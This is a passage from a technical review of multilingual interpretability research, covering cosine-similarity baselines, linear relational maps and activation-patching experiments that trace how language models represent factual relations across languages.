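| Pair of prompts | Raw cosine | Without the common part | Without the common and language parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation, two languages | 10/11 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Different relations, two languages | 9/11 | 0 | 0 |
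| Different relations, one language | 10/11 | 0.5 | 0 |

The raw value is hard to interpret because nobody knows the length of the common part in advance. If that length were 4.5 instead of 3, prompts about different relations in different languages would also have a cosine of 0.91.

In practice, a researcher has to estimate the common part, usually as the mean of many activations, and the result depends on which activations are averaged. Subtracting a mean over many relations and many languages gives roughly the 0.5 and 0 of the example. A mean over English and French alone also contains half of each language part, so subtracting it gives 1/3 and −1/3. Subtracting a separate mean for each language removes the language part, as in the last column of the table, but then the comparison only tests whether the relation parts match apart from a constant shift between the languages.

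### Baselines in real models

Activations in real models have a large common part. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the cosine between random pairs of token activations from texts in ten languages. In all 21 models they tested, the average exceeded 0.85 somewhere in the middle layers. Its maximum was lowest in BLOOM-560M, at 0.86, and reached 0.99 in some other models. This tendency of activations to point in roughly the same direction is called anisotropy.

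Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, found something similar for whole questions. They averaged each question's activations over its tokens and compared unrelated English questions. The mean cosine similarity ranged from 0.79 in Aya-Expanse-8B to 0.98 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A cosine of 0.9 between two languages would therefore be well above the baseline in Aya-Expanse-8B but below it in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

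They correct for the baseline μ with the formula

corrected cosine = (cos − μ) / (1 − μ)

In the worked example, μ is 9/11, and the same relation gets a corrected value of (1/11) / (2/11) = 0.5, which is also its value after subtracting the common part. When μ is close to 1, small errors in the cosines have a large effect on the corrected value. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the denominator 1 − μ is only 0.021, so an error of 0.005 in a cosine changes the corrected value by 0.24.

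Two papers use simpler baselines. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) subtracts the mean cosine similarity of non-parallel sentences from that of parallel sentences at each layer, and the difference is largest in the middle layers. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) divides the similarity between languages by the similarity between different samples in one language. If those samples were prompts about different relations, this ratio would be 1 in the worked example when the languages share the relation part and 0.9 when they don't, so a ratio close to 1 doesn't by itself show that they share it.

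Unrelated sentences differ in topic and grammar as well as in relation, so prompts with the same layout but a different relation make a better baseline. One can also use ranks, and check whether the French activation nearest to an English capital prompt comes from a capital prompt too. A common part that raises all the cosines equally doesn't affect the ranking. (Representational similarity analysis goes further and compares whole tables of similarities.)

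Subtracting the mean may not be enough in every model. In all the Qwen3 models and most of the BLOOM models, Holmström and colleagues found a layer where two directions, out of between 1,024 and 5,120, account for at least 98% of the remaining variance. Cosines in such a layer depend mostly on those two directions. A classifier that used only these directions did no better than chance at identifying the language of a text, but one that used all the others was 96 to 99% accurate. Activations from two languages can therefore be almost parallel and still contain enough information to tell the languages apart. A difference between their relation parts could be just as hard to detect from cosines.

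Averaging over all tokens, as Park and colleagues did, makes the result depend less on the last token but more on the length of the text. According to *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026), in an anisotropic model, whose vectors share a common direction, cosine similarity rises with the number of tokens whatever the content, because averaging brings the vectors closer to that direction. In four models for program code, the ratio of lengths alone explained 52 to 75% of the variance in how similar other programming languages were to Python. A human language that the tokenizer splits into more pieces may look closer to English for the same reason.

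### The KLAR experiment

Wang and colleagues used a baseline designed for relations when they ran KLAR, their set of parallel questions, through two models. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers, and 89.7% of its training text was English. BLOOM-560M has 24 layers and a more balanced training set, with 31.3% English. The experiment covered 12 languages for LLaMA2 and seven for BLOOM, and compared last-token activations between languages under three conditions:

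- **Same fact:** the capital of Canada in both languages.
- **Same relation, different object:** the capital of Canada in one language and the capital of Spain in the other.
- **Different relation:** the capital of Canada in one language and the official language of Spain in the other.

For the same fact, the cosine rose to about 0.8 in the middle layers and fell in the last ones, even for distant pairs such as English and Arabic. The 0.8 means little by itself, because random tokens in BLOOM-560M reached 0.86, though those tokens came from all positions in ordinary sentences and aren't directly comparable with the last tokens of questions. The layers at which the three curves separate are more informative.

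| What happens | LLaMA2-7B | BLOOM-560M | Stage that Wang and colleagues infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The different-relation curve drops | Around layer 9 | Around layer 9 | Processing the relation |
| The same-relation curve starts to drop | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Extracting the object |
| The same-fact curve drops | Layer 28 | Layer 19 | Switching to the output language |

Around layer 9, the similarity between two prompts' activations starts to depend on whether they ask about the same relation, but it still depends little on whether they ask about Canada or Spain. The country makes a difference a few layers later. The language of the prompt becomes important near the end, when the activations for the same fact in different languages move apart.

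Wang and colleagues also converted the activations at each layer directly into vocabulary probabilities, a technique called the logit lens. The correct answer began to rise in the ranking at layer 12 in LLaMA2 and layer 15 in BLOOM, both in English and in the prompt's language. From layer 28 in LLaMA2 and layer 19 in BLOOM, the English word dropped in the ranking while the word in the prompt's language kept rising. Between these two points, the top-ranked words were mostly English in LLaMA2 and came from several Latin-script languages in BLOOM.

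The evidence for a shared relation is the gap between the same-relation and different-relation curves. Prompt layout can't explain this gap because it is the same in both conditions, but the type of answer might. Two questions about capitals both ask for a city, whereas a question about an official language asks for a language. An activation that encoded only "the answer is a city" would produce the same gap, and Christ and colleagues found that many relation maps in English pick out properties as coarse as this. KLAR allows a stricter test because it includes both place of birth and place of death, which each link a person to a city. If English birthplace prompts are closer to French birthplace prompts than to French place-of-death prompts, the similarity must come from something more specific than the type of subject or answer.

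The object stage has a similar weakness, because replacing Canada with Spain changes the subject as well as the object. The drop at layer 12 might reflect the difference between Canada and Spain rather than the difference between Ottawa and Madrid. Comparing Brazil with Portugal on the official-language relation would separate the two effects, because the subject changes while the object stays the same. The logit lens result supports Wang and colleagues' explanation, since the correct answer starts to climb at the same layers.

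A high same-relation curve doesn't show that the model has matched individual facts, either. In controlled experiments with two languages, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) found that answers in the two languages relied on closely overlapping subspaces under all conditions. This shared space could emerge before the model had matched entities across the two languages. Showing that the model links Canada with "加拿大" requires a same-fact cosine higher than the same-relation cosine, which LLaMA2 and BLOOM had from the object stage onwards.

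Wang and colleagues tested the last stage by replacing it with a linear map from a late layer (30 in LLaMA2 and 21 in BLOOM) to the final layer. They fitted one map per language, shared by all relations, using 25 correctly answered questions per relation. The replacement raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. The test covered all of KLAR, including the facts used for fitting, so the gain on new facts may be smaller. The result still suggests that the last few layers do much the same thing for every relation in a given language.

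### The shared ending

Wang and colleagues note that the ending of KLAR's prompts, "The answer is:", affects the similarity between languages in the early layers, and that the effect depends on the tokenizer. LLaMA2's tokenizer usually treats the colon as a separate token, so prompts in most languages end in the same token and have similar activations from the start. Japanese and Chinese are exceptions because they use a different colon character. BLOOM's tokenizer often merges the colon with the preceding word, as in "is:" and "es:", but keeps it separate in Arabic, Catalan and French. English and French prompts therefore end in different tokens in BLOOM and are less similar in the early layers.

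In the worked example, suppose that the final token contributes 4 of the 9 units of squared length in the common part. If two languages end in different tokens, the dot product of their states loses these 4 units, and the cosine for the same relation falls from 10/11 to 6/11, even though the languages share the relation as fully as before. The cosine for different relations also falls, from 9/11 to 5/11, so the gap between the conditions is still 1/11.

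Real activations won't add up so neatly, especially after several layers. But the example suggests comparing conditions within a pair of languages rather than raw cosines between pairs. If English looks closer to French than to Chinese in LLaMA2's early layers, the colon alone may explain it.

### Linear maps in several languages

Cosine similarity compares the activations from two particular prompts. The linear relational embedding of Hernandez and colleagues, o ≈ βWs + b, describes how the object's activation depends on the subject's, so it could be used to compare the relation itself more directly. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, fitted such maps for word pairs in several languages.

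They started with English pairs from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 pairs each, and tested whether the matrix term, Ws, would work without the constant b. In GPT-J, the matrix alone matched the model's own output 90% of the time on 14 relations between word forms, such as "society" and "societies", compared with 95% for the full map. The constant mattered more on other relations, such as those between things and their colours, where the matrix alone matched the output 40% of the time and the full map 61%.

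Xia and Kalita then fitted maps for plurals and colours in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, using Llama-7b. Across the four languages, the matrix alone reached 56% on plurals and the full map reached 68%. On colours, the matrix alone reached 19%, adding only the constant to the subject's activation reached 45%, and the full map reached 70%. Hungarian, unlike the other three languages, forms words by stringing suffixes together, and Xia and Kalita conclude that the linear encoding of plurals doesn't depend on the type of language.

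However, they fitted and tested each map within one language. Their results show that plurals are roughly linear in each language, but not that the languages share a map. For example, suppose activations had only two numbers, and the French activations were the English ones rotated by 90 degrees. If the English plural map reverses the sign of the second number, the French map must reverse the sign of the first. Each map works perfectly in its own language, but the English map sends a French noun at (1, 2) to (1, −2), which is in exactly the opposite direction from its actual plural at (−1, 2).

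*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that were each trained on a single language and share no parameters. A single rotation, fitted on parallel sentences, carried facts from an English model to models of other languages. Patching in a rotated English activation switched the prediction to the capital from the English prompt in 85% of cases. An activation from the receiving model's own language did so in 98% of cases, and a random vector in about 50%. The rotation maps one language to another rather than subjects to objects, but it shows that two models can organize facts in similar ways while using different coordinates. Two languages within one model might do the same.

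Similar faithfulness in two languages may also have little to do with the relation. Rohweder and colleagues built a linear readout from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", without using relation templates or objects. They applied it to each subject's activation in OLMo-3-7B and recorded how highly it ranked the model's answer for a given relation. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's own map. A map may thus fit well mainly because the subject's activation already makes the answer prominent. If "France" strongly evokes Paris in both English and French, the capital map should fit well in both, whether or not the model processes "capital of" the same way in each language.

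Repetitive answers can also inflate faithfulness. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) warns that the model and the map may both keep producing the same default token. When Rohweder and colleagues asked for the university a person attended, the first token of the model's answer was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that always returned this token would match the model more than half the time. Equally high scores in two languages could therefore come from a default token in each.

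### Applying one language's map in another

A direct test would fit W and b on English subjects and apply them to French ones. For capitals, one would take the activation for "Royaume-Uni" from a French prompt, apply the English map and convert the result into a token. Either "Londres" or "London" would count as transfer of the relation. A map fitted in French would indicate the best possible score. For countries such as Australia, where the largest city isn't the capital, the English map for largest cities would be a good baseline. There seems to be no published test like this for a transformer.

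The closest precedent uses static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one vector regardless of context. In *Cross-lingual Word Analogies using Linear Transformations between Semantic Spaces*, Brychcín, Taylor and Svoboda (2018) used a separate set of these vectors for each of six languages. They aligned each pair of languages with a linear map fitted on a dictionary of 20,000 words. They took the difference between two word vectors in one language, such as "queen" − "king", mapped it into the other language's space and added it to a word there, such as the Spanish "hombre" (man). In this example, the answer was correct if "mujer" (woman) was the nearest to the resulting vector among the 300,000 most frequent words.

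Across nine types of relation, the offsets gave the right word an average of 43.1% of the time between languages and 51.1% within a language. The offsets therefore kept most of their accuracy between languages, though only after the alignment. Peng, Stevenson and colleagues (2020) explain in *Understanding Linearity of Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Mappings* that the word spaces of two languages are linearly related exactly when analogies in one are preserved in the other.

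The average combines very different results for different relations. For capitals, accuracy was 88.9% within Italian, 95.3% within English and 93.6% from Italian to English. For superlatives such as "bad" and "worst", it was 62.1% within Italian and 68.9% within English, but only 5.9% from Italian to English. An offset can evidently work well within each of two languages and still fail between them. Brychcín and colleagues note that in Italian the surrounding words normally distinguish a superlative from a comparative, so the superlative relation itself may differ between the two languages.

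These results may not carry over to transformers. A multilingual transformer learns all its languages together, so it may not need a separate alignment step. Its relations are also harder to capture with a plain offset. Hernandez and colleagues found that an offset is much less faithful than a full map with W and b.

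## Moving a relation from an English prompt into another language

Researchers have moved whole activations from English prompts into prompts in other languages. Fierro and colleagues patch the last-token activation of "France's capital is" into the same layer of a Spanish prompt. The output depends on what the English activation already contains at that layer, which could be the relation, the output language, the answer or none of these. Repeating the patch at every layer shows the order in which these appear. Nobody seems to have applied an English relation map to French subjects.

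In two decoder-only models, information about the relation reached the last token before information about the output language did. The models could often apply the relation from an English prompt to a subject named in another language. This is good evidence for shared relation information, but weaker evidence for a shared relation direction.

### Models and prompts

Two of the models are decoder-only: XGLM, with 7.5 billion parameters and 32 layers, and EuroLLM, with 9 billion parameters and 42 layers. The third, mT5, has 3.7 billion parameters, with 24 layers in its encoder and 24 in its decoder. The encoder reads a sentence with a blank and the decoder fills the blank, so the patch goes into the decoder.

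Fierro and colleagues took their facts from mParaRel, in English and ten other languages: Spanish, Vietnamese, Turkish, Russian, Ukrainian, Japanese, Korean, Hebrew, Persian and Arabic. For each model, they kept only the facts it completed correctly. This left too few facts in Japanese, Hebrew and Persian for EuroLLM, and too few in those three languages and Korean for XGLM. If a model put an article or another filler word before the object, they added that word to the prompt so that the next token was always the first token of the object.

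They first tried a simpler method, attention knockout, which stops the last token from reading chosen tokens over a few consecutive layers. Blocking the subject did the most damage in the later layers of all three models, while blocking the rest of the prompt did damage throughout the network. But in "La capital de Alemania es", the words around the subject convey both the relation and the language, so knockout can't show which of the two reaches the last token first. With patching, a researcher can choose two prompts that share the relation but differ in language, or the reverse.

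### What each output would mean

Fierro and colleagues used three combinations of prompts:

- Two English prompts with different relations and subjects, such as "The capital of France is" and "The language spoken in Germany is".
- Two languages with the same relation but different subjects, such as "France's capital is" and "La capital de Alemania es".
- Two languages with the same subject but different relations, such as "France's capital is" and "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is).

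The activation always comes from the prompt about the capital of France. The layers above the patch can still read the other tokens of the receiving prompt, so they can fill in whatever the activation lacks. This leads to the following predictions:

| The patched activation contains | Two English prompts | Same relation | Same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific yet | German | Berlín | francés |
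| Only the relation | Berlin | Berlín | París |
| Only the output language | German | Berlin | French |
| The relation and the output language | Berlin | Berlin | Paris |
| The answer, but no output language | Paris | París | París |
| The answer in English | Paris | Paris | Paris |

(With two English prompts, the output "French" is also possible. It would mean that the activation had brought along France but not the relation.)

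The same-subject test can show whether the relation or the output language transfers at an earlier layer. If the relation transfers first, patching at later and later layers should change the output from "francés" to "París" and then to "Paris". If the language transfers first, the intermediate output should be "French".

However, an output of "París" is ambiguous in this test. The model may have applied the relation "capital" to "Francia", or the activation may already have contained Paris itself, in a form not yet tied to a language. The same-relation test can separate these explanations. Its Spanish prompt is about Germany, so the model can output "París" only if the activation already contained Paris.

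### Relation first, then language

Fierro and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs for the two English prompts. Patches from the middle layers produced answers like "Berlin", which combine the relation of one prompt with the subject of the other, while patches from later layers produced "Paris". The change occurred around the layers where individual attention and perceptron blocks start to write the answer, as measured by applying the logit lens to their outputs. If the last token had contained "Paris" in some hidden form at earlier layers, patches from those layers should have produced it too.

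The results between languages are easiest to see in XGLM. The numbers below come from a version of the experiment without EuroLLM. Each percentage is the share of pairs for which the model gave the output in the column heading, apparently after patching at any of the layers. The headings use the Spanish example, so for Russian, "París" stands for the Russian name. The number of pairs varies because a pair counts only if the two languages spell the relevant answer differently.

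| Receiving language | Same relation: "Berlin" | Same relation: "París" | Same subject: "París" | Same subject: "French" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 39% of 140 | 1% of 155 | 49% of 75 | 7% of 82 |
| Vietnamese | 67% of 377 | 1% of 369 | 11% of 177 | 13% of 180 |
| Turkish | 53% of 253 | 1% of 260 | 47% of 36 | 33% of 15 |
| Russian | 53% of 588 | 2% of 565 | 64% of 187 | 6% of 177 |
| Ukrainian | 26% of 715 | 1% of 734 | 16% of 32 | 19% of 32 |
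| Arabic | 40% of 816 | 9% of 818 | 41% of 209 | 5% of 211 |
| All six | 44% of 2,889 | 3% of 2,901 | 40% of 716 | 9% of 697 |

In the same-relation test, the model often answered "Berlin". The English activation had carried over its output language, but the model still took the country from the Spanish prompt. These answers were most common where the model begins to extract the answer, so the output language must reach the last token shortly before that.

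In the same-subject test, "París" was more than four times as common as "French". Since "París" was rare in the same-relation test, most of these cases probably involve a relation without an output language, rather than a finished answer. EuroLLM also often gave answers like "París". Fierro and colleagues conclude that both models build a function vector at the last token in two stages, first adding the relation to look up and then the answer language, before applying the function to the subject.

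The pattern doesn't hold in every language. In Vietnamese and Ukrainian, "French" was slightly more common than "París". The Ukrainian result is weak evidence because it comes from only 32 pairs and Ukrainian isn't on XGLM's training list. Vietnamese is on that list and has 177 pairs, so its result is harder to dismiss. The relation-first order may not apply to Vietnamese, or English may take over more easily in Vietnamese prompts. Arabic is the other exception. It accounts for 72 of the 100 cases in which a finished answer seems to have arrived without its language.

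In the same-relation test, middle-layer patches in the decoder-only models barely lowered the probability of the receiving prompt's own answer, "Berlín", and in some languages they raised it. When the relations differed, the probability of the prompt's own answer, "francés", fell at earlier layers in all languages except Turkish and Korean. A middle-layer activation from English therefore has little negative effect on the probability of the prompt's own answer if it contains the relation that the prompt needs, and a larger one if it contains a different relation.

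### Why mT5 gives no clear order

In mT5, the relation is present at the last token in layers 15 to 21, and the output language reaches that token at around layers 15 to 19. In the same-relation test over nine languages, mT5 produced "Berlin" in 29% of 7,042 pairs, so it can also apply an English function to a subject in another language. But in the same-subject test, it produced "París" in only 3% of 1,594 pairs.

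mT5 could still store the relation and the language separately. For example, layer 15 might add two perpendicular vectors to the last token's activation, one for "capital" and one for "answer in English". The vectors would be separable, but no layer would have one without the other, so moving the whole activation would always move both.

Fierro and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the architecture. Every layer of mT5's decoder reads the same final encoder output, so there is no benefit to extracting the relation and the language at different layers. In a decoder-only model, the activations of earlier tokens change from layer to layer, and the last token may read each piece of information at the layer where it is clearest.

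The counts still provide slight evidence that the relation and the output language are separate in mT5. "French" appeared in 12% of 1,585 pairs and was more common than "París" in each of the nine languages. If anything, the output language sometimes transfers without the relation in mT5, which is the reverse of what happens in XGLM.

### The translation experiment

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) patched last-token activations in a translation task and concluded that the model determines the output language first. Their result is compatible with that of Fierro and colleagues because the two experiments established the order of different things, although both groups describe their findings as opposite.

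Each of Dumas and colleagues' prompts contains five translated words and a sixth word to translate, and ends with the quotation mark that opens the answer. One prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the other for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They took the activation at the final quotation mark of the German–Italian prompt and inserted it in the French–Chinese one, one layer at a time. Over 200 such pairs in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, they found three phases:

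- Up to layer 11, the model still produced the Chinese word for "lemon".
- From layer 12 to about layer 16, it produced "limone", the Italian word for "lemon".
- In the layers after that, it produced "libro", the Italian word for "book".

The output language is therefore in place by layer 12, but the concept is not in place until about layer 16. The middle phase was weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, so language and concept probably overlap more in those models.

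"Limone" corresponds to "Berlin" in the same-relation test. In both cases the model uses the word or country from the receiving prompt and the language from the other prompt, so both experiments show that the output language arrives before the answer. The relation in Dumas and colleagues' task is translation, which is the same in both prompts, so patching can't show when the relation arrives. Both sets of results are consistent with the relation arriving first, then the output language, then the answer.

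The tasks could still affect the timing. A translation prompt names its output language just before the answer and gives five examples of it, whereas "La capital de Alemania es" never mentions Spanish, so the model has to infer the output language from the words. In a translation prompt, the relation and the language also form a single instruction, "translate into Italian", which a model may well assemble in one step. The models differ too, since Llama 2 was trained mostly on English, and XGLM and EuroLLM on a more even mix of languages. Running the German–Italian prompts through EuroLLM would show how much the timing depends on the task.

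Dumas and colleagues also checked what the early layers contain by keeping the layout of the prompt but filling it with random words in random languages, so that there was nothing to translate. Patching from this prompt did not reduce accuracy up to layer 11, which suggests that until then the last token only marked where an answer should go. But when they patched from a prompt with almost no text before the quotation mark, accuracy fell from layer 4 onwards. Evidently, a mismatch in format can disrupt the output before any relation or language is involved. This may be why, in the decoder-only models, early patches from "France's capital is" lowered the probability of "Berlín" in most languages, even though both prompts ask for a capital.

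### Can a concept be averaged over languages?

Dumas and colleagues designed a test for the concept itself that could also be useful for relations. They patched activations at the last token of the word to be translated, in a chosen layer and all later ones. Patching in an activation for the German word for "book" made the French-to-Chinese prompt produce the Chinese word for "book". They then replaced that activation with an average over five prompts for translating the word from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into five different languages.

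If an activation is the sum of a concept part z and a language part, the average is

z + (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅) / 5

where l₁ to l₅ are the five language parts. If these are perpendicular and each has length 1, their average has length 1/√5, or about 0.45, while z keeps its full length. If concept and language are entangled, averaging should produce an unusable mixture. In fact the average raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. Averaging over five prompts with the same pair of languages didn't, so the gain came from the variety of languages. Llama 2 70B and four other models also gained from averaging.

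In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B. They left English out of the averages and scored complete words. From early in training, patching worked at least as well as ordinary translation for most language pairs, so concept transfer doesn't depend on English as the source.

But some of the gains came from resolving an ambiguous word or stopping the model from copying the French, rather than from better translation. Without a patch, the model could translate the French "avocat" as "avocado", where the dataset expected "attorney". Other languages don't share this ambiguity, so averaging over them favours "attorney". The model also tended to copy the French "tour" unchanged, and the patch made it write "tower" instead.

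The same caution applies to the Spanish answers that became more probable with an English activation. Fierro and colleagues infer that, for some languages, the relation from the English prompt is better than the one the model builds from the original prompt. That may be right, but the patch could also have made an awkward machine-translated question less ambiguous. Patching in an English activation from a differently worded prompt, or a Spanish one from a better-worded prompt, would help distinguish these explanations.

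### English as a default

Fierro and colleagues used English as the source language in all their cross-lingual experiments. Qian and Scherrer (2026) show why this could matter in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then patched the last-token activation from the good translation into the bad one.

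They compared this patch with three controls: the activation from a different sentence, the average activation for the good translations, and the difference between the averages for the good and bad translations, which they added to the existing activation instead of replacing it. If the content of the sentence matters, only the activation from the matching sentence should help.

In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, all four patches switched the output to English at about the same point. Patching with the matching sentence raised the overlap with the English reference translation by 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 at layer 16. Patching with a different sentence raised it by 7.8 and 28.5 points. The matching sentence gained an advantage only at layer 17. A multiple-choice reading test gave the same result. Accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17 with the matching activation, but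 stayed near chance (25%) with a different one.

Switches to particular languages other than English mostly came later, at layers 22 to 24, and were often incomplete. For example, at most 12% of outputs changed between Swedish and Nynorsk, a form of Norwegian. But switches to widely used languages in the Latin script came early, as they did for English, which is consistent with the early switch to Italian that Dumas and colleagues found.

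| Model | Switch to English | Content | Specific other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Layer 16 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Layer 18 | Layer 19 | Layer 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 |

Content here means the sentence to be translated or the answer to a reading question, so we can't tell from these layers when a relation such as "capital of" arrives.

An activation from any successful translation into English can switch the output to English, whatever the sentence. This is a problem for the same-relation test, because the model could produce "Berlin" by combining a general switch to English with the relation and subject from the Spanish prompt. That output alone therefore doesn't establish Fierro and colleagues' interpretation that the activation contains a complete function for answering with a capital in English.

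Using another source language would help show what determines the output language. If an activation from a Russian prompt makes the Spanish prompt produce the Russian name for Berlin, the activation contains the language of its own prompt. If it produces the English name, the model is defaulting to English. The gap between relation and language might also be wider with Russian as the source, if facts behave like translations and the model settles on Russian later than on English.

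### Could the answer come before the language?

Lu and colleagues conclude instead that models first recall a fact through a mechanism centred on English and then translate the English answer. A model can fail by making too little use of this mechanism or by mistranslating the answer. When Lu and colleagues added vectors to correct both problems, accuracy in the weakest language rose by more than 35%. Wang and colleagues' results on LLaMA2 suggest a similar order, since the answer started to emerge long before the model switched to the prompt's language.

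In such a model, the activations between recall and translation contain an answer that isn't yet tied to the output language. Patching one of them into "La capital de Alemania es" should often produce "París". XGLM did this in only 3% of pairs, which is strong evidence that recall followed by translation isn't its main route. Fierro and colleagues left out Llama models, so this evidence doesn't cover them. Running the same-relation test on LLaMA2 would directly check the order that Wang and colleagues inferred.

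### From transfer to a relation direction

The best evidence for shared relation information is the 40% of XGLM's same-subject pairs that produced answers like "París". In these cases, the model formed the relation "capital" while reading English, then seems to have applied it to a subject in another language and answered in that language. This is hard to explain without some shared processing in the later layers.

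The 40% success rate is hard to interpret because the experiment doesn't include a same-language comparison. Patching a capital prompt into an official-language prompt might fail just as often when both are in Spanish, which would mean that the failures come from patching rather than from the change of language. The counts also pool all relations, so a few easy ones could account for most of the successes. The test includes only facts the model answers correctly, so it can't show whether the English relation would help where the Spanish prompt fails.

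A pair of prompts that differ in all three respects would make the outputs much easier to interpret. Suppose one patches "France's capital is" into "El idioma oficial de Alemania es", which asks for the official language of Germany. Every possibility now has its own output:

| The patched activation contains | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing specific yet | alemán |
| Only the relation | Berlín |
| Only the output language | German |
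| The relation and the output language | Berlin |
| The answer, but no output language | París |
| The answer in English | Paris |

An answer of "Berlin" would now show that the relation and the output language both came from English, because the Spanish prompt doesn't ask for a capital.

Even this wouldn't establish a shared direction, because the patch still replaces the whole activation. A model could mark "capital" in English prompts by setting one number in the activation to 1, and in Spanish prompts by setting a different number to 1. If one unit in a later layer responds to the first number, another responds to the second, and both trigger the same search for a capital, the English activation would work in any Spanish prompt even though the two relation vectors are perpendicular.

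Qian and Scherrer's controls suggest a more specific test. Suppose an activation is the sum of a common part c, a language part (e for English, s for Spanish) and a relation part r. Averaging over many English prompts about capitals removes most of what is particular to each country. Subtracting the average for official languages gives

(c + e + r_capital) − (c + e + r_language) = r_capital − r_language

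The common part and the English part cancel out. Adding this difference to the activation of the Spanish prompt about Germany's official language gives

(c + s + r_language) + (r_capital − r_language) = c + s + r_capital

and the model should answer "Berlín". If r_capital and r_language were different vectors in Spanish, the sum would still contain the Spanish r_language, and the answer would probably be "alemán" or something confused. Real activations won't add up this exactly, so one would also need the same difference computed from Spanish prompts, as a measure of how well the method can work at all.

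## Function vectors from translated word-pair tasks

A function vector is a sum of the outputs of a few attention heads, and it contains less information about the original prompt than a complete activation. To extract one in French, researchers need French word pairs, which they usually get by translating an English list.

Opiełka and colleagues did this for seven relations and compared function vectors with what they call concept vectors, which come from different attention heads. Function vectors from French prompts transferred the relation to a mostly English prompt, but they also made the model answer in French. Concept vectors transferred the relation without the language, but they were weaker and had little effect unless the relation was already in the prompt.

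### Which relations survive translation

The seven relations don't translate equally well. The pairs below are illustrations.

| Relation | English pair | French version | Effect of translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | happy → sad | heureux → triste | Usually still an antonym |
| Category | cat → animal | chat → animal | Usually still a category |
| Cause and effect | rain → wet | pluie → mouillé | Usually still an effect |
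| Synonym | big → large | grand → grand | Can turn into copying |
| Plural | nose → noses | nez → nez | Follows French grammar |
| Past tense | run → ran | courir → courut, courait or a couru | One English form, several French ones |
| Translation | house → maison | maison → maison | Needs another pair of languages |

The main difficulty in translating antonym pairs is choosing the right sense and gender for each word. The translators for *Separated by an Un-common Language* (2015), which deals with word-similarity datasets, used the other word in the pair to choose the sense. For example, they chose the aircraft sense of "plane" when the other word called for it. A translation service can do this only if it receives both words together. One Spanish prompt from Opiełka and colleagues contains "inmaduro → madura", which pairs a masculine "immature" with a feminine "mature", so the gender changes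 along with the meaning.

Synonyms are riskier because two English words may have the same translation. A prompt with several pairs like "grand → grand" would teach the model to copy. *Multi-SimLex* (2020), a set of 1,888 word pairs in 12 languages, required translators to use different words within each pair, so they couldn't use the Spanish "coche" for both "car" and "automobile". This rule can change how the words are related. In Estonian, "wood" and "timber" both translate directly as "puit", so the translators used the compound "puitmaterial" for "timber". A model could get from "puit" to "puitmaterial" by adding "material", but no such addition turns "wood" into "timber". Opiełka and colleagues don't list a rule against identical words among their filters.

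For plurals and past tenses, a correct translation may still pose a different task. English "ran" is the same for every person, whereas French has several past tenses, most with endings that depend on the subject. *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages* (2018) dropped past tenses and comparatives from its Hindi dataset because they translated into phrases rather than single words. Its Polish past tenses mix perfective and imperfective verbs, which differ in whether they present an action as completed. Brychcín and colleagues kept only relations that exist in all six of their languages, but still had just 5 comparative pairs in one language and 77 in another. Grammar may therefore explain a difference between English and French past-tense vectors.

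Word pairs for a translation task can't be translated into another language without changing the task. In an earlier version of their experiment, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, used German-to-Spanish pairs as the counterpart to English-to-French ones. This changes both the input and output languages, so the two sets of pairs share only a very general idea of translation.

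### The prompts

Opiełka and colleagues took most of their English pairs from Todd and colleagues, whose lists include 2,398 antonyms and 2,881 synonyms. Todd and colleagues had used GPT-4 to filter out competing answers for the same word, such as "respuesta" and "contestar" for "answer" in a Spanish list. Opiełka and colleagues had GPT-4o generate about 1,000 pairs each for categories and causes. They then translated the data into French and Spanish with the online translator DeepL. Translation can introduce new competing answers.

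They built prompts in three formats:

- **Open-ended English:** five example pairs and a query.
- **Open-ended French or Spanish:** the same layout in the other language.
- **Multiple-choice English:** three examples and a query, each with four options labelled (a) to (d). The model answers with a letter. The wrong options are answers to other pairs from the same list.

Seven relations in three formats give 21 datasets, each with 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050 prompts. The experiment covered two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two of Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

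Switching from English to French changes the words but keeps the layout and the type of answer. A switch to multiple choice changes the layout, the number of examples and the form of the answer, and puts the answer in the prompt. Opiełka and colleagues checked whether the answer letters caused the separate grouping by having the model answer with a word from the list instead. Function vectors from multiple-choice prompts still formed a separate group.

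### How representational similarity analysis selects heads

For a function vector, a researcher selects the heads that do most to restore the right answer in a scrambled prompt. Concept vectors come from heads whose outputs are similar whenever two prompts have the same relation, whether or not the heads affect the answer. Opiełka and colleagues find them with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they proceed as follows:

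1. Run all 1,050 prompts and save the head's output at the last token.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts.
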